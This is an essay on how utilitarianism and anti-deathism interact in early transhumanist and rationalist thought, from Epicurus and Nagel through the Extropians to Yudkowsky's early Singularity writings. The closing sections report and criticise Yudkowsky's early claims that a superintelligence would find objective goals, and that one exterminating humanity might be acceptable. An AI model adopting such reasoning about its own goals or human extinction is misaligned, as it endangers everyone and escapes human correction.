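# Utilitarianism and anti-deathism in early transhumanist and rationalist thought

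## What the two views claim and where they conflict

Anti-deathism is the view that involuntary death is bad for the person who dies, at any age, and that people should prevent it if they can. Utilitarianism is the moral theory that ranks actions by the total wellbeing they produce, whoever enjoys it. Many early transhumanists and many members of the later rationalist movement were anti-deathists, and people in both groups often reasoned in ways close to utilitarianism. Both views treat the end of a happy life as a large loss, but they conflict over whether a new life can make up for that loss.

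Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology to overcome human limits. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, Max More quotes his 1990 definition, which is about carrying intelligent life beyond its present human form through science and technology. He also quotes the definition in the Transhumanist FAQ, which appeared under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name (2003) and lists technologies "to eliminate aging" among the movement's aims. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998) likewise puts ageing first among the limits to overcome, at least in the wording that the organisation Humanity+ adopted in 2009. The declaration also advocates the wellbeing of all sentient beings, so both views have some basis in it.

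The rationalist movement grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias (2006) and LessWrong (2009) and the essays Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for them. Its members try to form true beliefs and act effectively on them, using probability theory and research on cognitive bias. The movement has no special connection with the rationalism of Descartes. Many members are also transhumanists, and many worry that advanced AI could cause human extinction.

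### Four claims about death

Anti-deathists use the word "deathism" for the view that death, at least in old age, is acceptable or good. Their own position contains four claims:

- Death harms the person who dies.
- No age exists at which this stops being true.
- Ending ageing is an urgent practical task.
- Most acceptance of death is rationalisation: people make their peace with something they believe they cannot change, and then take that peace for a reason.

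People can accept some of these claims and reject others. Many think that death at 20 is a tragedy but death at 95 is not, so they accept that death can be a harm but deny that it is one at every age. MacLean (2024) takes roughly this view in *Longevity*, arguing that for most people who reach a reasonable age, living longer will not add value to their lives.

People who agree that death is bad can still disagree about how urgent it is to prevent it. Responding to the danger of overpopulation, the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey said that "the first priority is to end the slaughter" (quoted in Arrhenius 2008, *Life Extension versus Replacement*). In the blog essay *Is death bad?*, the writer calls his or her own future death a moral atrocity and intends to sign up for cryonics (preservation at very low temperature in the hope of later revival). But the writer does not plan to spend much time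 on longevity, because he or she thinks making dangerous new technologies safe matters more.

People can hold a true belief for bad reasons, so showing that they accept death because of rationalisation does not by itself show that they are wrong to accept it. *Is death bad?* also describes a circular argument that anti-deathists can fall into. They may argue that death is bad partly because of the grief it causes, and then, when most people don't seem to worry much about dying, reply that people would grieve more if they saw how bad death is.

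Anti-deathists usually want people to have the option of postponing death, in good health, for as long as they like, not compulsory immortality. Bostrom supports this because seventy years is often too short to finish even one major project, and because death also cuts off the growth of character. He asks what Beethoven or Goethe might have become had they lived longer, though he concedes that they might have grown rigid and grumpy.

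### Epicurus and Nagel on whether death is a harm

The oldest opposing argument denies that death harms the person who dies. In *Letter to Menoeceus*, the Greek philosopher Epicurus reasoned that good and evil require awareness, that death removes all awareness, and that death is therefore nothing to us. He added that death never coexists with the person it supposedly harms, because we no longer exist once it comes. He also argued that if something causes no distress when it arrives, there is no reason to be distressed by it in advance. Epicurus meant these arguments to remove the yearning for immortality, which he thought would make mortal life enjoyable. In his view, a wise person prefers the most pleasant life to the longest, just as they prefer the most pleasant food to the largest amount.

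The Epicurean argument does not depend on age, so if it works for a man of 90, it also works for a child of 6, which many readers will find hard to accept. It does not address the pain of dying, so an Epicurean could still want a cure for the diseases of old age. Rosenbaum, a modern interpreter, sets aside what anyone should feel about death and examines only whether it is bad for the one who dies, which is the only point anti-deathism depends on.

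Thomas Nagel (1970), in *Death*, gave the best-known modern reply. He agreed that being dead is not unpleasant, and argued that if death is an evil, it is because of what it takes away. To explain how a loss can be bad for someone who never feels it, he gave the example of a man whose friends betray and ridicule him behind his back. If only felt harms count, this man suffers no misfortune unless he finds out. Nagel thought this view had the explanation backwards, and that discovering a betrayal hurts because betrayal is already bad.

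To address when death harms a person, Nagel used the case of an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the mental condition of a contented infant. Nobody pities a real infant for being in that state, but we pity the adult because of the life he would now be leading. So a misfortune can befall a particular person without there being a particular moment at which he undergoes it, and on Nagel's account death is a misfortune of this sort.

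The Roman poet Lucretius had added that nobody minds the eternity before birth, which mirrors the one after death. Nagel answered that the two differ. A man would have gone on living if he had not died when he did, but anyone born much earlier than he was would have been somebody else, so the time before his birth deprives him of nothing. Nagel concluded that his account still left something out, because of a fantasy Robert Nozick had suggested to him. In it, people hatch from ancient spores and could have hatched thousands of years sooner. Hatching late would deprive a person of many years of life, yet nobody would feel about those years the way many people feel about death.

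Keats died at 25 and Tolstoy at 82, and people generally call only Keats's death tragic. Nagel agreed that Keats lost more, but wrote that this does not show Tolstoy lost little. He thought it may be terrible to die at 82 or "even at 806". It is hard to say how possible a longer life must be before its absence counts as a misfortune. The 2002 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a magic lamp. A man without one misses out on three wishes, but it would be silly to say that this harms him. Nagel answered that a life, seen from inside, has an open future with no natural limit. The fact that everyone dies proves little, since six months of agony before death would be no less bad if everyone suffered it.

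The encyclopedia credits Nagel with the claim that death is always an evil. In his closing sentence, however, Nagel says only that everyone may be heading for a bad end if more life would always be worth having, however long one had already lived. Transhumanists add that if medicine could halt ageing, living for extra centuries would no longer be a fantasy.

*Is death bad?* takes up a different challenge, from Derek Parfit's work on personal identity. If someone at 80 is only partly the same person they were at 25, the 25-year-old has less reason to dread dying at 80. The essay replies that this doesn't comfort people who are already old, and that the young could equally conclude that they should worry more about ageing.

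### What utilitarianism adds, and what it does not

Utilitarianism can also be divided into four parts. Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right or wrong depends only on its outcomes. Welfarism is the view that only wellbeing makes an outcome good. Aggregation means adding benefits and harms across people, so that many small ones can outweigh one large one. Impartiality means that a unit of wellbeing counts the same whoever has it. The simplest combination of these is total utilitarianism, which holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing.

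An anti-deathist need not accept consequentialism or impartiality. Arrhenius reports that de Grey appeals to a fundamental human right to carry on living, and consequentialists don't usually start from rights. De Grey also claims that failing to extend a life is morally no different from shortening one, which many consequentialists would accept. Some contributors to a LessWrong discussion dropped impartiality, saying that a year of their own life was worth more to them than a year of someone else's.

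Rationalists also often talk about maximising expected utility, which is different from utilitarianism. Expected utility theory concerns consistent choice under uncertainty. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that if a person's preferences between gambles meet a few conditions of coherence, one can give every outcome a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility (found by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results). The utilities represent the person's preferences, whatever those are.

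A choice from *Is death bad?* shows how little follows from maximising expected utility. One option is another 25 years of healthy life for certain. The other is an even chance of another 60 years or of imminent death. The gamble gives more years on average, 30 against 25, so a person whose utility equals the number of years will take it. Another person's utility might be the square root of the number of years, so that each further year matters less. That person gets an expected utility of 5 from the certain option and about 3.9 from the gamble, and refuses it. Both people maximise expected utility, and both consider only their own lives.

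Utilitarians also have a technical problem, because they need a common unit to add up different people's utilities. No such unit exists, since multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes none of that person's choices. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader refused to spend time on utilitarian puzzles until someone produced a method for comparing utilities between people. Another wrote that "hedons are not utilons", meaning that units of pleasure are not units of preference. If they were, a machine that delivered constant pleasure would be everyone's best choice.

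### People who might never exist

Adding up wellbeing is fairly straightforward when the same people will exist whatever one does. But many choices also affect who will exist, and two views disagree about how to count those people. On a person-affecting view, an outcome matters through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway, and creating new people has no value in itself. On an impersonal view, people whose existence depends on the choice count too.

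Gregory Lewis, in *How much life does a man need?*, compares two worlds. In the first, Ann is the only person and has 10 units of wellbeing. In the second, Ann and Bob have 6 each. On the impersonal total view, the second world is better, by 12 units to 10. A strict person-affecting view counts only Ann's wellbeing, because only she exists in both worlds, so it ranks the first world higher.

Nagel's account of death leans toward the person-affecting side. He argued that a loss must be a loss for someone, so Beethoven's childlessness may have been sad for Beethoven or for the world, but it was no misfortune for the children he never had. In a passage that Arrhenius quotes, the philosopher John Broome argues similarly that it cannot be better for a person to live than never to have lived, because without the life there would have been nobody for things to be worse for.

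The person-affecting view runs into trouble when it ranks several outcomes. Lewis describes three worlds, each containing two people. In the first, Ann has a welfare of 2 and Bob has 1; in the second, Bob has 2 and Carol has 1; in the third, Carol has 2 and Ann has 1. If each comparison counts only the people who exist in both worlds, the second world is better than the first because Bob gains, the third is better than the second because Carol gains, and the first is better than the third because Ann gains. The ranking is circular, even though total welfare is 3 in every world, so it cannot guide choice. *Is death bad?* adds that person-affecting theories can rather easily endorse human extinction, provided that no existing person loses by it.

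Impersonal views also have a problem, which Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. They imply that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of very happy people. Lewis concedes this but still thinks circular rankings are a worse problem. The choice between the two views remains open, and what one should say about replacement depends on it.

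### Ten lives or one

Suppose one place in the world is available for 800 years. It can hold either ten people in succession who live 80 years each or one person who lives 800. If every year is equally good, which is better?

The LessWrong post *Life Extension versus Replacement*, which shares its title with Arrhenius's paper, first posed the choice between one person living 800 good years and ten people, one after another, living 80 good years each. Total utilitarianism ranks the two outcomes equally because both contain 800 good years. Arrhenius reaches the same tie with a case in which five billion people either live for 200 years or live for 100 and are followed by five billion others. An anti-deathist cannot be indifferent between the one life and the ten, because the ten involve nine more deaths and, on Nagel's account, the first person loses 720 good years by dying at 80. The total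 utilitarian counts that loss too, but the good years of the nine people who follow offset it in the total.

Several other rules break the tie. The table counts one unit of wellbeing per year and assumes that the first occupant exists either way.

| Rule | Ten lives of 80 years | One life of 800 years | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | 800 | 800 | Neither |
| Average per life | 80 | 800 | One life |
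| Total, less a critical level of 40 per life | 10 × (80 − 40) = 400 | 800 − 40 = 760 | One life |
| Total, less what anyone loses compared with the alternative | 800 − 720 = 80 | 800 | One life |
| Total, with extra weight for the worse off (square roots) | 10 × √80 ≈ 89 | √800 ≈ 28 | Ten lives |

Because averaging favours the long life, the LessWrong post changes its example to compare giving an existing person an extra 100 years with creating a new person who lives for 100. The change is meant to keep the average equal, but it does so only if one averages over years. Averaging over whole lives still favours extension. That result gives extension little support in any case, because an averaging rule can recommend adding very bad lives as long as they raise the average.

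Under Broome's critical-level rule, adding a life improves an outcome only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds a fixed threshold. The threshold is subtracted once for each new life, so the rule favours fewer, longer lives. But it has to be very high to match ordinary judgement. In Arrhenius's example, parents can either give their existing child 80 very good years or have a second child who gets 80 while the first gets only 41. Even with a threshold of 40, the rule favours having the second child, by 41 to 40. High thresholds also have disturbing implications. At 40, the rule ranks adding one person whose life is worse than nothing, at minus 10, above adding a hundred people with 39 good years each, because the first lowers the total by 50 and the second by 100.

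Counting what people lose compared with the alternative comes closest to the anti-deathist's thought, since the first occupant has a complaint and her nine unborn successors do not. But enough additional people can outweigh that complaint. Suppose ten people have 10 units of wellbeing each, for a total of 100. If they are cut to 1 unit each and two hundred newcomers are added with 1 unit each, the original ten contribute 10 for their wellbeing and minus 90 for their losses, and the newcomers contribute 200. The total is 120, so the outcome with short lives again ranks higher. If losses instead take absolute priority, then sparing one person a pinprick can outweigh the happiness of a vast population. Arrhenius saw no acceptable position between the two.

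Lewis goes further and argues that life extension is immoral. He would maximise G(f₁) + G(f₂) + … across everyone who ever lives, where f is a person's lifetime wellbeing and G rises more slowly as f grows, so an extra year adds more to the total when it goes to a short life than to a long one. The universe can support only so many years of life, and he wants to spread them over more people. One objection is that this rewards making lives ever shorter, and Lewis accepts that the best lifespan may be shorter than the natural one.

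The preference for extension may not depend on the value of outcomes. Krister Bykvist, whom Arrhenius cites, suspects that the case of the parents draws on a special duty toward children who already exist. An anti-deathist can accept this explanation, but would then have to give up the claim that the long life makes the world better. Masny (2025), in *Extension and replacement*, observes that the preference is popular but that a fully compelling justification is hard to find, and proposes a new one.

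Total utilitarians can still favour extension if the years are not equally good. They may not be, partly because ten successive lives include more childhood than one long life. If childhood lasts 15 years, it takes up 150 of the 800 years in the ten lives and only 15 in the long one. *Is death bad?* credits Anders Sandberg with the point that longer lives would waste proportionately less time in early childhood and in the ill health of old age. Ten deaths bring more bereavement than one, which also favours extension. Boredom counts against extension if it makes the later centuries even slightly worse than the years of the people who would otherwise have lived them.

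Reason's *Radical Life Extension and the Problem of Malthusian Hells* retells a case from the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, in which a drug against ageing leads to one billion long-lived people instead of two billion with ordinary lifespans. Russell Blackford, a critic of Singer, gives the long-lived people 4.5 units of happiness a year for 150 years, or 675 billion units in all. If the larger population lives the same total number of years, it has more happiness overall whenever its average is above 4.5 units a year, so a small difference in the average can decide which outcome is better for a utilitarian. The utilitarian case against death therefore depends on how good later years are and could go either way, while an anti-deathist already counts a person's loss in dying as a reason to extend her life.

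### Whose deaths count

The same division appears on a much larger scale with AI. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, might discover how to stop ageing, but it might also kill everyone. Building it sooner could save people who would otherwise die each year, but rushing may raise the chance that nobody survives.

If only people now living count, death from ageing and death from a badly built machine are the same kind of loss to the same people, and it can make sense to accept some risk of death from the machine to escape death from ageing. On an impersonal view, extinction is worse still because it also prevents the lives of everyone who would have come later. *Is death bad?* puts their possible number at trillions upon trillions and concludes that the safety of the technologies comes first, even if ending death is an urgent moral priority. Nagel's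 deprivation account gives no reason to count these people, since on that account those who never live suffer no misfortune. Anyone deciding how fast to build such a machine must first settle whether only the deaths of the living matter or whether the loss of all future lives also counts.

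## Immortalists, Extropians and the first transhumanist organisations, 1962 to 2002

Hopes of defeating death are far older than utilitarianism. *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) starts with the Sumerian king Gilgamesh, who found a herb of immortality and lost it to a snake. Of the later forerunners Bostrom names, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and Enlightenment philosopher, came closest to the modern view. Condorcet asked whether medicine might one day leave accidents and a very slow wearing out as the only causes of death. He did not think people would become immortal, but thought they might live, with no fixed limit, until they found life a burden. Benjamin Franklin wished he could be preserved with a few friends in a cask of Madeira and revived a century later. Bostrom also compares transhumanists with John Stuart Mill, the English liberal and utilitarian,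 because they share his concern for individual liberty and for everyone's welfare. But the people who campaigned to abolish death in the 1960s argued mainly from what their readers would want for themselves.

### Ettinger, Harrington and the immortalists

Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, launched the idea of cryonics in 1962 with *The Prospect of Immortality*. He argued that people should have themselves frozen when they die, for two reasons. Chemical activity stops at low enough temperatures, so a body in liquid nitrogen will hardly change however long it stays there. Medicine also keeps improving, so doctors may one day be able to repair both the damage from freezing and whatever killed the patient. The argument assumes that the reader wants to go on living, and it needs no premise about anyone else's wellbeing. *Man into Superman* (1972) moved from survival to improvement,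 describing ways technology might remake the human body.

The novelist Alan Harrington wrote more about why people should refuse death than about how they might escape it. He opened *The Immortalist* (1969) by calling death an imposition on the human race that is no longer acceptable. He thought religion had once allowed people to live with the prospect of their own extinction, but that most could no longer believe in it and would have to overcome death physically. He wanted society to pay scientists to find a way. His assumption that people need religion to accept death is doubtful, since Epicurus and his followers accepted it without expecting an afterlife. An immortalist can drop that assumption, though, and rely on Nagel's argument that death deprives people of good years whether or not they have accepted it.

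By the 1980s immortalists had organisations and magazines. In *Cryonics Volume 6(8)* (1985), the newsletter of the Californian cryonics organisation Alcor, editor Mike Darwin reviewed the film *Cocoon* and called it the first immortalist movie. In the film, some residents of a Florida retirement home recover their youth in a pool that visiting aliens are using. The aliens offer to take them to a place where nobody ages or dies, but if they go they will never see their grandchildren again. Darwin praised the characters for weighing what they would lose and then making what he considered the right decision.

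The same issue contains a comic glossary by Richard Marsh that answers common excuses for accepting death. To "Dying is natural", Marsh replies, "That makes it good?" When someone objects that cryonics is selfish, he challenges them to name anything they do that isn't. He does not argue, as a utilitarian would, that cryonics benefits other people. He also concedes a good deal to Epicurus, writing that death itself is nothing to be afraid of because it is simply nonexistence, and that the terrible thing is to face the imminent loss of everything valuable. But he still defines death as the elimination of everything people value, so he does not accept that it is harmless.

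### The word "deathist"

Marsh filed the excuses under "Stupidity", and his glossary has no entry for "deathist". This is only weak evidence that cryonicists had not yet coined the word, because the glossary is a joke and deliberately unfinished. The earliest printed use cited in *deathist*, an entry in the online dictionary Word Spy, is from Douglas Groothuis's book *The Soul in Cyberspace* (1997). Groothuis reported that the Extropians, the libertarian transhumanists around Max More, used the word for people who did not believe that technology could overcome death. The Extropians had therefore probably been using it for some time.

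Perry (2004) defined "deathism" more exactly, as the view that death is inevitable and final and that people should see this in a positive light. He compared deathists to the fox in the fable who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Fight Aging!'s *Is "Deathism" a Useful Term?* (2013) still treated the word as a neologism without a settled meaning, and used it for any view that promotes death, nearly always death from ageing.

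People have applied the word "deathist" to others who hold quite different views. The astronomer Martin Rees told a group of Californian cryonicists that he would rather end his days in an English churchyard than in a Californian refrigerator, and they called him a deathist. His preference about his own death does not commit him to thinking that other people's deaths are good. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski wrote in 2016 that a leading technology investor would call you a deathist for pointing out that research into immortality is delusional. That objection concerns what science can achieve. Perry's definition would not cover someone who thinks that death is a terrible evil but that nobody will ever cure it.

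### Max More's Extropian principles

More grew up in Britain as Max O'Connor and changed his name to express the aim of constant improvement. According to The Observer (1995), he was the first European to sign up with Alcor to be preserved after death, while still an Oxford student. He then moved to Los Angeles for a doctorate in philosophy and met Tom Morrow, with whom he started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They used "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. The first print run was 50 copies, according to Ben Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed*. The Extropians' email list opened in 1991, and More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute the next year. Many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on the list. Its contributors came to include the young Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hoped to hasten superhuman AI.

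More published the first version of the Extropian principles in 1990 and revised them repeatedly. The list member Hal Finney recalled in an exchange with More (1996) that the 1991 version had a principle called "Cooperative Diversity". By August 1992, "Spontaneous Order" had replaced it, in a text that the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted. A spontaneous order arises from many people's separate decisions without anyone designing it, as prices do in a market. More connected this principle directly with the free market in *The Extropian Principles* (1996), replaced it with "Open Society" in the 1998 version, and kept that change in *Principles of Extropy* (2003).

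| Year | What people should seek | Principle for society |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | "Unlimited lifespan" and "infinite existence" | Spontaneous Order |
| 1996 | "Unlimited lifespan", with immortality among the goals of technology | Spontaneous Order, embodied in the free market |
| 1998 | "Indefinite lifespan" | Open Society, with a separate principle of Self-Direction |
| 2003 | "Open-ended lifespan" | Open Society and Self-Direction |

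More's language about death became milder. In 1996 he wanted to examine "any plausible means of conquering death", including uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. In the matching passage of 1998 he wrote only of controlling ageing and extending vitality, although his introduction still challenged the inevitability of death. The change from "unlimited" to "indefinite" also made the aim more modest, because a life with no fixed end can still end some day. In *v2.5 vs v3.0*, a subscriber comparing two versions was depressed to find one of his three favourite principles, "Boundless Expansion", missing. More explained on the list that other people had thought it suggested a wish to "pave over the universe".

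His politics softened as well. In 1996 he described humanity as evolving away from tribalism, feudalism and democracy, towards power shared among autonomous agents coordinated by the market. Two years later he wrote that people could pursue Extropian goals in many kinds of open society, but not under theocratic, authoritarian or totalitarian rule.

### Why the principles are not utilitarian

More's principles do not define a total amount of wellbeing to maximise. In 1996 he defined extropy as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth. He did not include happiness in the list, and he offered no way to weigh one person's extropy against another's.

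More also placed limits on how anyone may pursue these goals. In *Order Without Orderers* (1991), he wrote that transhumanists wanted such radical changes that they had an obligation to think about constraints on pursuing them, and he proposed respect for spontaneous order as one. In both 1996 and 1998 he rejected coercion, whether for the "good of the whole" or to protect individuals from themselves. Suppose a government could bring forward a cure for ageing by ten years by forcing a thousand people into a dangerous trial. A total utilitarian would weigh the thousand against the millions the cure would save, and would approve of the trial if nothing worse followed from it. More's principles rule out the trial, even though he shares the aim of curing ageing.

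Extropians also accepted weaker obligations to other people than utilitarians do. In 1998 More described benevolence as a virtue, a disposition to be helpful, but "not as an obligation to sacrifice our interests". He wanted Extropians to concentrate on transforming themselves and to influence others only by example and persuasion. Even their concern for the distant future could rest on self-interest, since he described long-term thinking as appropriate for people who seek an unlimited lifespan. The Ottawa Citizen (1995) similarly reported that Extropians cared about the environment because they planned to live in it themselves, not for the sake of their grandchildren.

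More's reading lists are further evidence of this. They include Ettinger and Harrington on death, Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, and David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, which derives morality from bargains between self-interested people. The 1996 list adds Jan Narveson's *The Libertarian Idea*. Neither list includes Bentham, Mill or Singer. More warned that listing a book did not mean he fully agreed with it, so the lists are only a rough guide to his beliefs.

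Libertarianism is a more natural label for the principles than utilitarianism, although More often defended liberty by its results. He argued that compulsion breeds ignorance and that market prices carry more information than any planner could gather, and in 1998 he called law and government means to happiness and progress. Mill defended liberty partly on similar grounds. A utilitarian could adopt the principles as rules of thumb for these reasons, but would have to give one up when breaking it would do enough good, and More allowed no such exception for coercion. James Hughes's *The Politics of Transhumanism* quotes Goertzel describing the Extropians' outlook as "libertarian transhumanism". According to Bostrom, More later distanced himself from the libertarian side of Extropianism.

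### David Pearce and the abolition of suffering

The British philosopher David Pearce focused on suffering rather than death. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he argued that people should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in humans and other animals, first with better drugs and later by changing genes. He argued that the capacity to suffer evolved because it helped animals spread their genes, and that this is no reason to keep it once technology offers an alternative.

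One objection is that pain is useful. People who cannot feel it injure themselves, and dissatisfaction drives people to change things that are going badly. Pearce answered with what he called gradients of bliss. If a person's mood ranged from very good to superb, she could still tell better from worse and act on the difference, but her worst moments would be happier than most people's best are now. Nobody has built a mind like this, so we don't know whether it would respond to danger as reliably as ours do.

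Bostrom describes Pearce's ethics as hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that pleasure is the only good and suffering the only evil. Pearce has also called himself a negative utilitarian, meaning that he puts reducing suffering first. The difference has little practical effect on most of his programme, because a hedonistic utilitarian also has strong reason to abolish suffering, but it greatly affects what one should think about death.

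### How negative utilitarians rank death

Suppose a woman has 40 years left to live, and each year would contain 10 units of happiness and 2 of suffering. If she dies now, a total utilitarian counts a loss of 40 × (10 − 2) = 320 units. A strict negative utilitarian counts only the 80 units of suffering that her death prevents. If the pain of dying and the grief of her friends add 50 units, her death still reduces total suffering by 30 units. Nagel's deprivation account gives a strict negative utilitarian no reason to think her death is bad, because the happiness she misses carries no weight.

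Weaker versions of the theory count happiness but give suffering extra weight. If a unit of suffering counts w times as much as a unit of happiness, her remaining life is worth 40 × (10 − 2w), leaving aside the grief and the dying. This is positive if w is below 5. At w = 3 she would lose 160 units by dying, so a moderate negative utilitarian can agree that her death is bad. At w = 6 her remaining years are worth minus 80, even though she may consider her life very good.

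Negative utilitarians can still support anti-ageing research, because ageing causes a great deal of illness, fear and bereavement. If every year of life contains the same suffering, they can also agree with anti-deathists that one life of 800 years is better than ten successive lives of 80, since the ten lives include ten deaths and more mourning. But a strict negative utilitarian favours the long life only because it contains less suffering, and would prefer that none of these people existed. No anti-deathist can accept that reasoning.

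The philosopher R. N. Smart raised this difficulty in 1958. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly, and argued that a negative utilitarian would have to want the ruler to use it. Pearce has replied that nobody could plan or carry out such a thing painlessly, and that even thinking about it causes distress. This is reasonable as practical advice, but it doesn't answer Smart's case, because Smart stipulated that the destruction would be painless.

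Pearce's own programme would remove the negative utilitarian's reason to welcome death. If each of the woman's 40 years contained 10 units of happiness and no suffering, her death would prevent nothing bad, and she would lose 400 units of happiness, which would matter on any version of the theory that gives happiness some weight. A strict negative utilitarian would still be indifferent to a painless death that nobody mourned. Pearce can object to such a death only if he values happiness in itself.

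### The World Transhumanist Association

Bostrom and Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998. They wanted an organisation for transhumanists of all political views, and a more academically respectable movement than the ones critics had called cultish. The association was loosely organised until 2001, when Bostrom met the sociologist Hughes and the philosopher Mark Walker. It then adopted a constitution, and by about 2005 it had roughly 3,000 members from more than 100 countries. It took the name Humanity+ in 2008. Hughes wanted governments to regulate new technologies for safety and make them available to everyone, which would give the state a much larger role than most Extropians would accept.

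The association had two founding documents, the Transhumanist Declaration and the Transhumanist FAQ. Bostrom produced the FAQ as a near-consensus statement, and more than fifty people commented on drafts. More and Pearce contributed to it. In the 2003 edition, Bostrom argued that whether something is natural has no bearing on whether it is good. He summed up the transhumanist position on dying as "death should be voluntary". He held that people should be free to extend their lives or arrange for cryonic suspension, and called voluntary euthanasia, with informed consent, a basic human right.

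This formula suited people with different moral theories. Pearce could accept it because it forced nobody to go on suffering, and More because it left the decision to the individual. The formula does not follow from total utilitarianism. If someone with many good years ahead freely chooses to die, total wellbeing is lower than it would have been, so a total utilitarian has some reason to regret the choice and perhaps to prevent it.

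The declaration's signatories advocated the wellbeing of all sentient beings, including animals and any future artificial minds that can have experiences. This comes closer to utilitarianism than anything in More's principles, because it drops the assumption that only humans matter. But advocating everyone's wellbeing does not commit the signatories to maximising its sum. They gave no rule for trading one being's wellbeing against another's, and they also endorsed autonomy and individual rights. In the 2009 wording they acknowledged responsibilities towards "generations that will exist in the future", which leaves open whether creating additional people would be good.

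They addressed danger from the beginning. In the declaration's early wording, they said it would be tragic if fear of technology kept its benefits from people, or if a disaster involving advanced technology drove intelligent life to extinction. In the FAQ, Bostrom wrote that future technologies could cause human extinction and urged people to analyse the risks before they materialised. More had also recommended care with powerful technologies in 1998, but in the same passage he favoured "surging ahead" over stagnation.

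### What the founders agreed on

The people who built these organisations agreed that nobody should have to age and die merely because humans always have, and that individuals should decide for themselves whether to use the technology. The two groups were also in contact, and More thanked Bostrom for comments on the 1998 principles and then helped with Bostrom's FAQ.

The founders did not agree on a moral theory. More was an individualist who ruled out sacrificing people for the general good. Pearce was a utilitarian, and the only founder who based his whole programme on utilitarianism. Ettinger and Harrington had argued against death without relying on it. Bostrom wrote for an association open to people with any of these views, and its documents reflect that openness. The 2009 wording of the declaration lists reducing the risk of extinction, preserving life and relieving grave suffering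 among its urgent priorities, without ranking them for cases where they conflict.

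## Death as a reason to hurry AI, and the turn to caution, 1996 to 2004

Eliezer Yudkowsky was 17 when he urged his fellow Extropians to hurry towards the Singularity, the moment when technology produces minds more intelligent than ours. He took the word from the writer Vernor Vinge, who thought nobody could foresee what would happen after that point. In *Sites*, an announcement on the Extropians' email list, Yudkowsky (1996) advertised his new essay *Staring into the Singularity* and its "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Six years later he concluded that the kind of AI he had wanted to build would have killed everyone.

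### 150,000 deaths a day

In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and who works to bring it about. Explaining how he had come to the cause, he wrote that "Every day, 150,000 humans die". That is about 55 million people a year, or just under one per cent of the six billion then alive. The figure includes deaths that a cure for ageing would not prevent. Yudkowsky used it because he hoped to solve all the world's problems at once, including child abuse, poverty and torture as well as old age.

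His argument for speed had four premises, which he spread over several texts:

- About 150,000 people die each day, and their deaths are bad.
- A superintelligence could put an end to death.
- A sufficiently intelligent mind would find out what is right and act on it.
- Waiting would not improve the outcome.

If all four are true, each day of delay costs up to 150,000 lives.

The surviving copy of the principles is dated 1 January 2000, but Yudkowsky told the Extropians' list in October 2000 that the principles needed revision, and he was still revising the copy in April 2001. He may therefore have added the death figure at any time up to then. *Staring into the Singularity* is harder to date. A LessWrong reader commenting on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* noted that the earliest copy they could find dated from 2000 and linked to an organisation that did not exist in 1996.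 Quotations from the essay are therefore weak evidence of what Yudkowsky thought at 17, and the emails of 1996 are better evidence.

This argument is closer to utilitarianism than anything in More's Extropian principles, because the reason it gives for acting is the total number of deaths among strangers all over the world. But Yudkowsky accepted people who became Singularitarians for selfish reasons, as long as they were willing to share everyone else's fate. He said many transhumanists held selfish ethical theories, which he thought was partly an overreaction to communism. He also had a personal reason for opposing delay, since all four of his grandparents were living and he wanted them to stay alive.

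### Why he expected a superintelligence to be good

In *Re: Singularity-worship*, a December 1996 post to the Extropians' list, Yudkowsky explained his confidence. He began with how people question their goals. Someone crosses a room to get a tissue so that she can blow her nose and stop an itch. If a tissue is already within reach, she has no reason to cross the room, so it helps her to ask what each goal is for. Most human goals lead back to something that evolution or upbringing gave us, and evolution provided no justification for the goals it gave us.

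Yudkowsky argued that a mind much smarter than ours would automatically question those goals too. It would look for a goal that justified itself and depended on no other, which he called the Meaning of Life. He expected this goal to be the same for every mind, because it would not depend on the mind that found it. Until a superintelligence found the goal, it would have good reason to keep searching, as he was doing when he made the Singularity his interim goal. He concluded that superintelligences would be ethical and "won't knock us off". He also opposed giving them built-in rules like science fiction's Laws of Robotics, because he thought they could backfire badly.

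A list member writing as Twirlip had asked why the meaning of life should be the same for every observer. To Twirlip, for example, the meaning of a chicken's life was to feed Twirlip. Yudkowsky replied that a self-justifying goal would be like a First Cause, which by definition depends on nothing else. His reply describes such a goal but gives no reason to think one exists.

The tissue example doesn't support Yudkowsky's conclusion either. The woman still wants to stop the itch, and she gives up crossing the room because of how she judges it against that goal. When a mind questions its final goal, it has no further goal to judge it by, so it may keep the one it has, however intelligent it is. Yudkowsky had mentioned in passing that his conclusion depended on whether the Meaning of Life could override a mind's built-in goals. He later came to think that a mind able to modify itself precisely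 would tend to preserve its original motives.

Yudkowsky's early opposition to death also depended on what morality turned out to require. In the 1996 post, he wrote that if human lives had no objective meaning, then ethically speaking he did not care whether superintelligences ground people up for spare atoms. In the principles, he considered what to do if every superintelligence were certain to exterminate humanity. He thought creating one might still be a goal everyone could share, because dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. Most anti-deathists would reject this, because the people killed would lose the years they might have had, whatever replaced them.

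### Why he thought waiting was pointless

Yudkowsky argued that somebody would eventually create either a superintelligence or a superweapon, and that people could choose only which came first. He most feared a war fought with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms. He wanted the superintelligence first because, unlike a weapon, it can have a conscience. This argument is about survival and would apply even if nobody died of old age.

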